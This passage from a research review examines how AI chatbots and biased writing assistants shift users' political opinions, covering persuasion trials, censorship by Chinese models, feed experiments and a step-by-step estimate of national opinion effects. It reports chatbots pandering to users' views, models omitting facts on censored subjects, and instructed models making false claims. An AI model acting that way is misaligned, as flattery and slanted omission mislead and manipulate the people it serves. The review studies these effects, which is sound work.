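People also use language models to help them write. In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues had people write with an assistant that favoured one side of an issue and found that it affected their views (described in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, 2023). Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues followed up with two large experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, 2,582 people took part. They wrote about a social issue, and some of them saw autocomplete suggestions that favoured one side.

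The autocomplete suggestions moved people's attitudes towards the program's side by about half a point on a scale of 1 to 5, or roughly 12 points out of 100, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. The issues included the death penalty and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be able to vote. The shift was about five times the effect of GPT-4o's default history summaries. It also exceeded the effect of reading pre-written arguments for the same side, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*.

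The researchers explain the shift by saying that people tend to adopt views they write down. This can't fully explain it, because the views of people who didn't accept the suggestions shifted too. Perhaps reading a suggestion while deciding what to write is enough to make people think of reasons for the suggested view.

Most participants didn't notice the bias or their own change of view. Warning them before or after they wrote made no difference, Scientific American reports, although warnings have reduced the influence of chatbots in conversation. People may not recognize an unfinished sentence as an argument, even if they have learned to expect persuasion.

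These experiments suggest that help with essays and translations could matter more than one would expect from its lack of political content. A student who writes about Taiwan with a Chinese model might repeatedly see Beijing's terms in its suggestions. But the Cornell researchers built their program to favour one side and had people write about that issue. An ordinary model would rarely offer anything comparable, so the 12-point figure is a poor guide to the effect of an occasional loaded word.

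### How far models can move people when told to

Trials in which chatbots are told to persuade give a rough upper limit on how much a model's default behavior can shift views in a single conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such trials, with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on one of 707 political issues on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models for about nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

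Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points on average, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points. Some techniques that work for human campaigners, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction. Giving models personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. Combining the most effective models, training and instructions raised the effect to 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed with the statement.

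Nine of the models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and the trials showed that Chinese models can persuade British people too. But the trials provide no evidence about Qwen's own defaults, because the models argued for whichever side the researchers assigned on British political issues, and the researchers had retrained seven of the nine.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested models instructed to persuade voters before three national elections in 2024 and 2025 (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Participants knew that the model would try to persuade them. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him (Waldron, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, 2026). In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposition voters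 by about 10 points. The experiments used both DeepSeek and GPT-4o (The Star, *Studies*, 2025).

The difference between countries is probably due mostly to the candidates. By late 2024 nearly every American had a settled opinion of Trump, while many Canadians and Poles were judging less familiar politicians. This explanation fits Karell's guess about September 11. It also means effects measured on the most polarised American questions may understate the effects elsewhere.

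#### Why facts matter so much

The number of checkable factual claims a model made best predicted how persuasive it was. Across the instructions Hackenburg and colleagues gave, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, while the most persuasive combinations used about 22. When Lin, Czarnek and colleagues stopped their model from using facts, it became far less persuasive.

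Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model instructed to make things up was no more persuasive than the same model told to use real information. David Rand, who worked on both projects, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". More persuasive models did make more false claims, but this seems to be a by-product of making more claims overall.

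This helps explain how a chatbot could persuade people without being told to. Its ordinary answers to political questions are also full of facts, which the reader has usually asked for, but it doesn't consistently pick facts that favour one side. The less balanced its selection, the closer its effect should come to that of a model told to persuade. Rand also told Waldron that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission", which is a fair description of many Chinese models' answers about China.

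In the British trials, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. People who ask follow-up questions may therefore shift their views more than the participants in the Wikipedia comparison, who read one answer.

#### What remains after a month

Much of the immediate shift from a single conversation fades. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted British participants again a month after their conversations with GPT-4o and found that 36% of the effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. Those figures cover only the people who responded to the follow-up. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues found that about a third of the effect remained after several weeks, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated*.

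None of the trials of default or secretly slanted models described here reports a comparable follow-up. If the 2.5-point effect of the default history summaries faded at the same rate, about 1 point would remain after a month. It might fade faster, since reading a summary takes less effort than arguing for nine minutes. It might also fade more slowly, since people who don't realise they have been influenced have no reason to reconsider.

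### Default and instructed effects on one scale

The table converts the average effects to points out of 100. It leaves out DeliberationBench because the 9 and 13 points there count movement in both directions. It also leaves out the opinion task with GPT-3.5 because its odds can't be converted to points.

| What the model did | Who took part | Average shift | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarised history by default | Americans | 2.5 | Shu and colleagues |
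| Summarised history with a conservative framing | Americans | about 3 | Shu and colleagues |
| Summarised history with a liberal framing | Americans | about 5 | Shu and colleagues |
| Suggested slanted text to writers | People writing about a social issue | about 12 | Williams-Ceci and colleagues |
| Argued for a presidential candidate | Americans who opposed the candidate | 1.5 to 3.9 | Lin, Czarnek and colleagues |
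| Argued for a candidate or party leader | Canadians and Poles who opposed the candidate | about 10 | Lin, Czarnek and colleagues |
| Argued for a policy, told only to persuade | British adults | 8.3 | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Argued for a policy, told to use facts | British adults | 10.6 | Hackenburg and colleagues |

The history experiment allows the cleanest comparison because similar people read about the same events. The default text had half the effect of the liberal framing. But the researchers asked the model to write from a liberal viewpoint, not to persuade readers, so an openly persuasive text might have had a larger effect.

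The default summaries had roughly a third of the effect of the short written messages in the British trials, which moved people by about 7 points. This comparison somewhat understates the default's relative effect, because the British control group read no persuasive message, while readers of GPT-4o's summaries were compared with people who had read Wikipedia on the same subject. Together, this comparison and the previous one suggest that a default has between a third and a half of the effect of deliberate slant or persuasion, at least when the subject is unfamiliar and the default clearly leans one way.

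That fraction shouldn't be applied to every answer. GPT-4o's summaries of strikes and protests leaned in a consistent direction, but its explanation of a tax bill may hardly lean at all. If the foreign model and the likely alternative lean the same way, the difference between them will be smaller than the effect of either one alone.

### No trial of a censored model on a censored subject

Researchers do not appear to have published a trial in which they randomly assigned people to a censored Chinese model or an uncensored one, let them ask about a subject China censors, and measured their opinions afterwards. In their audit of Chinese models, Pan and Xu say only that censorship "may shape" what users learn, as Euronews reports. *Analysis of LLM Bias*, which compares DeepSeek with ChatGPT, cites the four-point shift among undecided American voters as evidence that hidden leanings can change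 attitudes, but doesn't measure whether DeepSeek causes such a shift.

Each available substitute lacks something important. Incerti and colleagues used real Chinese state messages and asked people to sign a petition about Tiananmen, but the messages were videos. Liu and colleagues used a chatbot labeled as Chinese, but it was actually GPT-4o and did not discuss Taiwan or Xinjiang. DeliberationBench used a real Chinese model with its defaults unchanged, but only on American policy and chatbot design.

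The experiment that comes closest to testing censorship itself is reported in *The Impact of Media Censorship*. Researchers gave people in China access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone did not lead people to look for politically sensitive information, but temporary encouragement did, and those who then acquired the information changed in broad and substantial ways. This suggests that missing facts can matter a great deal to people who would otherwise have learned them, but very little to people who would never have looked. However, the participants lived under the government in question, so information about it affected them far more directly than information about Xinjiang affects a Kenyan.

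#### How an omission could change opinion

A censored answer can affect a user's political views without making any argument. Suppose a student in Nairobi asks ChatGPT about the detention of Uyghurs and gets ten relevant facts. If each fact lowers the student's opinion of China's government by 0.3 points, the rate from the British trials, that opinion falls by 3 points. If the student had asked DeepSeek instead and it had refused to answer, the student's opinion would have stayed the same, 3 points higher than after using ChatGPT.

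The 3 points are only illustrative, because the rate comes from models that were trying to persuade, and a student who gets a refusal can ask another chatbot. More of the difference would probably remain if DeepSeek had answered but left out the detentions without saying so.

The importance of factual claims also suggests that official framing is weak when it conveys almost no information, as in a sentence about "a community with a shared future for mankind". A detailed but one-sided account of new schools, rising incomes and terrorist attacks in Xinjiang makes many factual claims, and could plausibly move a reader as far as a model instructed to persuade would. Chinese models that now give long, fluent answers instead of refusing may therefore be more influential than earlier ones, even if audits give both the same score for slant.

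#### Almost no evidence from outside the United States

The trials described above that tested chatbots in their default form all used American participants, as did the trial of GPT-3.5 with a hidden slant. The British, Canadian and Polish trials used models told to persuade. There seems to be no published trial of a chatbot's ordinary political answers in Africa, Latin America or Asia, where DeepSeek has many of its users and ChatGPT is just as foreign.

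Effects outside the United States could be larger or smaller than those found there. People new to a subject such as Xinjiang may change their views more easily, but they may also forget sooner what they were told. American models differ most from opinion in many countries on religion and family, but people's views on these subjects tend to be old and firmly held, so one conversation may change them very little. The American trials can't settle this because they never exposed people to a foreign model whose values were very different from those they grew up with.

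## What happens over months of chosen, repeated use

In most chatbot trials, people have one conversation on a subject the researchers picked and answer questions about it minutes later. Ordinary users pick their own subjects, come back for months, and hear from other sources in between. Repetition and a lack of rival sources could make a model's defaults matter more than they do in a single session. Forgetting, competing sources, users' own choices and models' tendency to agree with users could make them matter less.

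### How repeated answers add up

Suppose each slanted answer moves a user by s points, and a fraction r of that movement is left when the next slanted answer arrives. After many answers the total settles at

s / (1 − r)

In the British trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, roughly 40% of the shift from one conversation remained after a month. At that rate, someone who gets one slanted answer a month, each worth 1 point, ends up about 1.7 points from where they would otherwise be. With one answer a week, about 81% of each shift remains when the next answer arrives, and the person ends up about 5 points away. With one a year, each shift has almost vanished before the next answer arrives.

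The formula probably overstates how much the effect builds up, because the tenth answer a user gets about Xinjiang mostly repeats the first nine. The effect of a single conversation can also fade further than it does in the British trials. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 percentage points just after the conversation to 1.9 when the researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026.

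Repeated use can do little to shift most people's views on the subjects where Chinese and Western models differ most, because most people rarely ask about them. Under the partly invented figures used earlier for DeepSeek, the average user asks about such a subject once in about eight years. Repetition matters more for subjects that come up often, such as family and religion, where American models differ from local opinion in many countries. It also matters more for the few people who ask about China every week, such as students of Asian politics.

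### Seven weeks with a different feed

The best evidence on weeks of real use comes from social media. In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between an algorithmic feed, in which software selects and orders the posts, and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. That summer, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The main results cover the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

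About a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed beforehand. The table shows the effects, in percentage points, of switching these people to the algorithm and switching everyone else off it.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
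| Has an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |

Switching the algorithm on made people more conservative about policies and current events by 0.12 standard deviations overall, which would be 3 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. It did not change which party they identified with or how they felt about the other side. Switching it off had no significant effect on any political outcome. About 3,750 people took part in that half of the experiment, enough to rule out a shift of the same size in the opposite direction.

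A 3-point shift is small for seven weeks of regular use. GPT-4o's default history summaries shifted readers' opinions almost as much in one sitting, though few of those readers had firm views on the events.

The algorithm's influence seems to have lasted because it changed whom people followed, and turning it off doesn't remove the accounts they added. It showed users more posts by conservatives and by political activists on both sides, and 58% fewer posts by news organisations. People whom Gauthier and colleagues switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists. If these people had then used a chronological feed, the share of posts by conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

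The contrast may also reflect differences between the two groups. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the contrast, but people who choose their own settings may also react differently in ways the survey didn't measure. The shift seems to have come almost entirely from Republicans and independents, so the algorithm mostly moved people who were already open to its slant.

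### Why the Facebook and Instagram experiments found nothing

Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms had suggested that feeds do not affect users' politics. During the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one. Users saw quite different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and hostility to the other party did not detectably change. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a related experiment, in which researchers cut the posts that 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. None of the eight attitudes they measured changed.

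These results are compatible with the one from X, because Guess and colleagues only switched an algorithm off, which did nothing on X either. By 2020 many of the users had probably spent years following accounts that Facebook had suggested. Gauthier and colleagues cite other experiments in which people did change when they stopped using Facebook altogether, and so lost those accounts too. Leaving the platform reduced political polarisation in 2018.

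The choice of outcomes also explains some of the difference. The Meta experiments mainly measured polarisation and views of the candidates, which are hard to change during a presidential campaign, and the X experiment found no effect on polarisation either. The platforms may also differ in content. X's algorithm favoured conservative posts, whereas one that amplifies both sides equally could leave average opinion unchanged.

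Taking a chatbot away from its regular users is therefore a poor test of whether it changed their views. If DeepSeek had shifted opinion in a country, a ban might not reverse the shift. But the parallel with X is loose, because chatbot users don't build up a list of accounts whose posts they keep seeing. The nearest equivalent is a chatbot's recommendation of a news source. *AI Pandering* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT and Grok, found that the chatbots recommended different news sources to users with different politics. A user who subscribes to one of those sources will keep getting its news even after forgetting the conversation.

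Experiments on individuals also miss what happens when a whole population uses the same system. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this point about the Meta results, since an algorithm can change what people write as well as what they read. Similarly, if many journalists draft articles with one model, its wording will reach readers who have never used it.

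### When no other source disagrees

NTV's effect in Russia suggested that a channel matters more where there are few other sources. Enikolopov, Rochlitz and colleagues (2022) note in *The Effect of Independent Online Media in an Autocracy* that independent television had an effect of similar size in Italy, where Silvio Berlusconi controlled most channels.

They ran their own experiment in Russia before the 2016 parliamentary election. TV Rain, the country's only remaining independent television channel, was online behind a paywall and had an average audience of about 40,000. The researchers surveyed 1,211 people by telephone and gave a random group of them a month's free access. Among people who got their news from traditional media, most of it under state control, the offer reduced voting for the ruling party regardless of their earlier voting plans. Among people who got news from social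 media, the offer made the ruling party's supporters more likely to vote for it and other people less likely, and these two effects cancelled out.

How much users hear from other sources depends on the subject as well as the country. A Kenyan who asks DeepSeek about a tax bill will hear about it again from newspapers, radio and neighbours. The same person may hear nothing more about Xinjiang for a year, so nothing would correct a slanted answer, though little would reinforce it either.

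### Fox News viewers who watched CNN

People usually go back to the sources they prefer. *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) describes a 2020 experiment by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla. They recruited 763 regular viewers of Fox News, the conservative American channel, who watched it for an average of 14 hours a week in the evenings. They offered about 40% of these viewers, chosen at random, $15 an hour to watch its rival CNN instead. Those offered the money had to pass quizzes about the CNN programmes to get paid, and they watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week for four weeks.

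Three days after the payments stopped, the CNN group knew and believed different things from the unpaid group. They were more supportive of voting by mail and less likely to think that Democrats were trying to steal the election. Their attitudes to policing, race and climate change had barely moved. Picot reports in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that their rating of Trump fell by 3 points on a feeling thermometer, a scale of how warmly people feel towards someone, and that the experiment had no visible effect on how they voted.

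Watching about 23 hours of a rival channel, and less Fox, lowered viewers' opinions of a very familiar politician by 3 points. This is a useful check on trials in which nine minutes with a chatbot shifts policy views by 8 points or more. Part of the difference comes from the subject, because models that argued for a presidential candidate also moved opposing American voters by much less than 8 points.

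Two months later, most of the group had returned to Fox and the changes in opinion had faded. Forgetting may explain some of this, but Broockman and Kalla also think a favourite channel "replenishes" its viewers' beliefs each time they watch. In a television interview reported by Columbia Journalism Review, Kalla said viewers "don't want to engage in watching all sides".

A foreign chatbot could be like either channel, depending on how much someone relies on it. For someone who asks it two or three political questions a year and watches local television every night, the chatbot is like CNN in this experiment, and the television will probably undo any effect it has. But someone who gets most of their news from one chatbot is like a regular Fox viewer, and each use would renew the effect of the model's defaults. Such people are still uncommon, since only about 10% of people use a chatbot for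 news in a given week.

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) extends this argument to AI in general. It predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits, that most people will still consume little political news, and that lasting changes in public opinion will be hard to produce. The prediction seems sound for political news but is less convincing for homework, translation and family advice, which people seek out in large quantities and where a model's answers can also convey its values.

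A chatbot also has less effect when competing sources offer much the same information. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), British participants researched political topics with Claude, GPT-4, Mistral or a search engine. The chatbots increased political knowledge about as much as the search engine did. For users who would otherwise search the web, using a chatbot may therefore make little difference on ordinary topics.

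### Facts that nobody looks for

Broockman and Kalla found that Fox and CNN both left out news that was bad for their own side. Fox said little about Trump's mistakes in the pandemic, and CNN said little about his success in getting Israel and several Arab states to establish relations. Broockman and Kalla's experiment drew on Chen and Yang's trial of uncensored internet access in China.

For *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang recruited about 1,800 university students in Beijing. Some already paid for software that bypasses China's internet blocks. The researchers gave such software free for 18 months to 963 randomly chosen students from the rest, and encouraged 650 of those to read foreign news. For the first two months, they sent newsletters about foreign news sites. For the next two, they sent quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which students could find on the front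 page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*.

Free access alone had almost no effect. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* reports that nearly half the students never used the software, and that fewer than 5% of those given no encouragement used it to read foreign news. The students seem mainly to have underestimated how much they would value the news. Fear of surveillance probably didn't deter them, since 77% of the men and 62% of the women who took part used the software to look at pornography at least once.

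Encouragement raised average reading time on the *New York Times* site from nearly zero to 5.6 minutes a week, and students kept reading after the quizzes ended. They learned about events that Chinese media had censored, trusted their government less and became more pessimistic about the economy. About 23% of the newly exposed students later paid to keep their access. Across all the outcomes, access and encouragement together moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 55th, or about 0.2 standard deviations, which is 5 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25. A group that got the encouragement without the software helped rule out the newsletters and quizzes alone as the cause.

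A chatbot's silence about Xinjiang therefore makes no difference to a student in Nairobi who never asks about Xinjiang or related topics, because an uncensored model wouldn't mention the detentions either.

Omissions matter more when the question is broad. The student might ask for a summary of China's policy towards its minorities without having heard of the detention camps. A franker model would probably mention them and give the student a reason to ask more, much as the newsletters did in Beijing. If the model leaves them out, the student doesn't learn about them and is less likely to ask follow-up questions. Over months, those missing questions could matter more than the original omission. A study that counts questions about censored subjects would miss this effect, because questions the student never asked don't appear in the chat history.

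The Beijing result is probably an upper limit for users elsewhere, because they would not be reading about their own government and can come across the same facts in the ordinary press.

### Models that take the user's side

A chatbot can also shift its answers towards each user's opinion. Let m be the answer a model would give by default, u the user's own view, and w the weight the model gives to that view, all on the same opinion scale apart from w, which runs from 0 to 1. The user then gets

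answer = (1 − w) × m + w × u

Suppose one model's default is 80 and another's is 40. If neither gives any weight to the user's view (w = 0), their answers to the same user will be 40 points apart. If both give it a weight of 0.25, the gap shrinks to 30 points. The choice of model therefore matters less when models move further toward their users' views.

Two studies from 2026 show that models shift towards their users' views. For *AI Pandering*, researchers had AI programs play users with various political outlooks and talk to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. These simulated users revealed their leanings only indirectly. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of the conversations, and they expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts with different users. They shifted most for the users with the most extreme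 views.

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. It put the same question in the vocabulary of each side, for instance "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". The answers differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, in the direction of the wording. Changing the words reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of the comparisons for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. Local products built on open-weight models may therefore shift further towards their users' views than ChatGPT does. Models also shifted towards the user's side when told the user was liberal or conservative.

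Building a claim into the question had a larger effect (1.14 points), but this figure is harder to interpret. One version might mention the pressure that immigrants put on public services and the other their contribution to growth. A model's answers can agree with both claims and still express the same position on immigration.

Neither study shows whether Chinese models shift toward a user's views on the subjects that China censors. They may well shift less on those subjects, because a developer risks failing the regulator's test if its model drops the official position on Taiwan as soon as a user writes "the country of Taiwan." The developer therefore has a reason to train the model to keep that position. A model that refuses to answer doesn't shift toward the user's views at all. Agreement with users probably weakens American models' defaults on gender or immigration more than it weakens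 Chinese models' defaults on Taiwan.

A model that agrees with its users might also push them apart, but the formula doesn't imply this. An answer halfway between a user's view and the model's default still gives the user a reason to move towards the default, though a weaker one. Users would move apart if the model's answers were more extreme than their own views, or if hearing their own opinions repeated with new arguments made them more certain. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues raise the possibility that models reinforce existing divisions, but they did not test any effect on users.

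DeliberationBench found some uncertain evidence of opinions moving slightly apart, but most of the evidence from users so far points the other way. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a two-wave experiment with 1,968 people, found that GPT-4 could make people hold their views less strongly but not more strongly. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, found that a model without instructions to persuade still shifted opinions, and shifted them more among people who had initially disagreed with it, which tends to bring opinions closer together. Most of this evidence comes from short experiments, though, and a model with a year's memory of a user's politics might behave differently.

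### Long-term trials of chatbot use

No completed trial seems to have randomly assigned people to months of ordinary chatbot use and then measured their political views. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that month-long trials are feasible. Its 981 participants sent more than 300,000 messages in four weeks, but the outcomes were psychological and social, such as emotional dependence. *Talk2AI* (2026) covers more than 30,000 turns of conversation from several sessions with the same people, but the conversations were persuasive, so they are better evidence about repeated persuasion than about a model's defaults.

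The nearest completed political trial is short and narrow. *BallotBot* (Ash, Galletta and Opocher) randomly assigned Californian voters to a chatbot with access to the official voter guide or to an ordinary digital guide, and surveyed them three times in the weeks around the November 2024 election. The chatbot helped people answer detailed questions about the ballot measures. Because it was built on an official guide, the trial reveals little about how a general chatbot's own slant would affect them.

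A larger trial, registered as *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information* (2026), is under way in Benin, a low-income country where any leading chatbot would be foreign. The researchers planned to recruit 3,000 university students around the presidential election of April 2026. A third would get free use of a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp, a third would get both that chatbot and a fact-checking one, and the rest would get neither. Students could use the chatbots as they liked for about six weeks, with paid quizzes to encourage use. The outcomes include policy positions, opinions of candidates and votes. The public trial register lists the trial as ongoing until June 2027.

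The Benin trial should give the first good estimate of how a chatbot affects political views in a country with few other online sources. But it compares having a chatbot with not having one, so it can't isolate the effect of the model's slant.

A planned trial in Latin America might come closer. Cao (2024), in *Estimating the Political Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, registered a design in which 12,000 people in 20 groups get different AI tools and news reports, and researchers track their political attitudes for several weeks. The public entry doesn't name the tools, so it is unclear whether any are Chinese. The trial's end date moved from May to October 2025 (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), and the current entry gives 31 December 2026 but still lists the trial as "in development".

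The design closest to a year of ordinary use is only a proposal. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* outlines a six-month trial in which 600 to 900 people would use a chatbot freely, use one instructed to present several perspectives, or have no access to the designated chatbot. With 200 to 300 people per group, the trial would probably miss any effect smaller than 3 or 4 points, assuming a standard deviation of 25 points and fairly stable opinions. The proposal also notes that people without access could use another chatbot.

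## An estimate of the total shift, worked step by step

Nobody has measured the effect of months of ordinary use, so an estimate of the total shift has to combine separate figures for slant, reach, response and retention. Some of these figures come from other subjects or media, and some are guesses, so the estimate is only good to an order of magnitude. Calculating it is still useful because it shows which guesses matter.

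### The combined formula

Let d be the shift that the slant gap causes in one relevant conversation, in points out of 100. If a fraction r of it remains when the next such conversation takes place, the earlier formula for repeated answers puts a regular user d/(1 − r) points from where the likely alternative would have left them. If a is the share of adults who have such conversations, the average shift across the country is

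national shift = a × d/(1 − r)

If d is 0.5, r is 0.4, and people have one relevant conversation a month, each of them ends up about 0.83 points from where they would otherwise be. If 10% of adults have such conversations, the national average moves by about 0.08 points.

d leaves out any shift that the likely alternative would also have caused, so it is usually much smaller than the full effect of a conversation.

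### Where the inputs come from

| Input | Central value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Working-age people who use AI | 14% (Global South), 27% (Bulgaria) | Measured |
| AI users who use a Chinese model | 25% | Assumed |
| Conversations per user about subjects such as Xinjiang | 0.13 a year | Mostly assumed |
| Adults who discuss a contested value with an American model each month | 10% | Assumed |
| d for views of China | 3 points | Borrowed from written summaries and videos |
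| d for domestic policy | 0.25 points | Assumed (a trial found no difference) |
| d for a contested value | 0.5 points | Assumed |
| r after one month | 0.4 | Measured, for models told to persuade |
| r after five months or more | 0.14 | Measured, for models told to persuade |

*U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026) used website traffic from 135 countries and found that American models had about 93% of visits worldwide in August 2025, but Chinese models had reached 20% in 11 countries. Suppose that in a country where Chinese models are popular but not dominant, 14% of working-age people use AI and a quarter of those users use a Chinese model. Then about 3.5% of working-age people would use a Chinese model. On the earlier assumptions about how often users raise subjects such as Xinjiang or Taiwan's status, about 0.5% of working-age people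 would ask it about one of them in a given year.

In Bulgaria, for example, Microsoft estimates that 27% of working-age people used AI in late 2025, and most of them presumably used American products. For the 10% in the table to be right there, more than a third of Bulgaria's AI users would have to discuss religion, gender or family with a chatbot every month.

For views of China, the estimate of d starts at 2.5 points, which is how far GPT-4o's history summaries moved readers compared with Wikipedia. Chinese and American models differ more about Xinjiang than GPT-4o and Wikipedia probably do about a 1919 strike, so 3 points seems reasonable. Videos can have larger effects. In the TikTok experiment by Incerti and colleagues, each extra minute of pro-China influencer videos raised Americans' favourability towards China by about 3 points. The high value for d is 8 points, roughly what Hackenburg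 and colleagues found for models told only to be persuasive. Neither value is lowered to account for the model being foreign, because a Chinese label made no detectable difference in the trial by Liu and colleagues.

On domestic policy, Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference between DeepSeek and five American models. That result is consistent with a d of zero, but also with a d of a point or two. The central value of 0.25 allows for DeepSeek occasionally turning to official Chinese rhetoric, which CEIAS found in about a quarter of its answers on politically sensitive topics in other countries.

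The 0.5-point figure for contested values is a guess. It is lower than the figure for history summaries because views on religion and family are usually firmer than views on a forgotten strike. In the closest trial, *The AI's Poker Face*, people talked aloud about feminism with a model that either had no assigned position or had instructions to maintain one without trying to persuade. This is closer to everyday use than a debate is, but the researchers still chose the position.

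Retention is better measured, though results differ between trials. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), only about 21% of a chatbot's effect on warmth towards the other party remained after a week. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the effect on moral judgments was larger after two weeks than immediately after the conversation. If r were 1 or more, the total shift in the formula would grow without limit, but the second experiment had only about 50 participants.

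The effect also doesn't fade at a constant rate. If 40% survived each month, about 0.01% would be left after ten months. Yet *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that 14% was left after five to ten months, with most people contacted near the end of that range. Part of the shift seems to fade quickly while the rest lasts. Suppose 14% of each shift lasts all year and the rest fades fast enough to leave 40% of the total after a month. Twelve monthly conversations worth 0.5 points each would then add up to about 1.5 points, instead of the 0.83 points from a constant 40%. A constant r of 0.65 gives nearly the same total as this mixed pattern, so 0.65 is the high value for monthly conversations.

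### Three cases

The table treats working-age people as if they were all adults. A positive shift means movement towards the model's side.

| Case | Estimate | Adults exposed (a) | d | r | Shift per exposed person | National shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese model, views of China | Low | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| | Central | 0.5% | 3 | 0.14 | 3.5 | 0.02 |
| | High | 4% | 8 | 0.25 | 10.7 | 0.4 |
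| Chinese model, domestic policy | Low | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Central | 3.5% | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| | High | 8% | 2 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| American model, contested value | Low | 2% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| | Central | 10% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| | High | 20% | 2 | 0.65 | 5.7 | 1.1 |

All three central estimates are below a tenth of a point. The American model has the largest, although its effect per conversation is a sixth of the Chinese model's effect on views of China. Its estimate is larger because twenty times as many people talk to it about the relevant subject, and they do so more often.

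The order is reversed for the people who ask. A Kenyan who asks DeepSeek about Xinjiang once a year might end up 3.5 points more favourable to China than if they had asked ChatGPT. That is a noticeable change, but it barely affects the national average because so few Kenyans ask.

The high estimates are unlikely because they require every input to be high at once. If the three inputs were independent and each had a one in ten chance of being that high, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. The high estimates are useful mainly as an upper limit. Even with generous assumptions, a Chinese model's defaults move a typical third country's average view of China by less than half a point.

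Where a model's position causes a backlash, as it might in Taiwan, d would be below zero.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time from its low to its high value and keeps the others at their central values. Each cell shows the resulting national shift in points.

| Case | Changing d | Changing the share exposed | Changing r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese model, views of China | 0.003 to 0.05 | 0.003 to 0.14 | 0.015 to 0.02 |
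| Chinese model, domestic policy | 0 to 0.08 | 0.006 to 0.02 | 0.009 to 0.015 |
| American model, contested value | 0.02 to 0.33 | 0.02 to 0.17 | 0.06 to 0.14 |

For views of China, exposure matters most. Its high value is forty times its low value because nobody outside the companies knows how often users ask about China. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* likewise argues that exposure to digital content in general varies far more than the content's persuasiveness, so exposure can matter more for mass persuasion.

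For the other two cases, d matters most. On domestic policy, the available trial's estimate of d is not distinguishable from zero. On contested values, no trial has compared an American model with the newspaper, priest or relative someone might otherwise have consulted.

Retention matters least, although it has been measured most precisely. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.65 only slightly more than doubles the result. Warnings also make little difference compared with these uncertainties. The strongest warning DiGiuseppe and Robison tested cut persuasion by 28%, while plausible estimates of d for contested values differ by a factor of twenty.

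### Where the formula goes wrong

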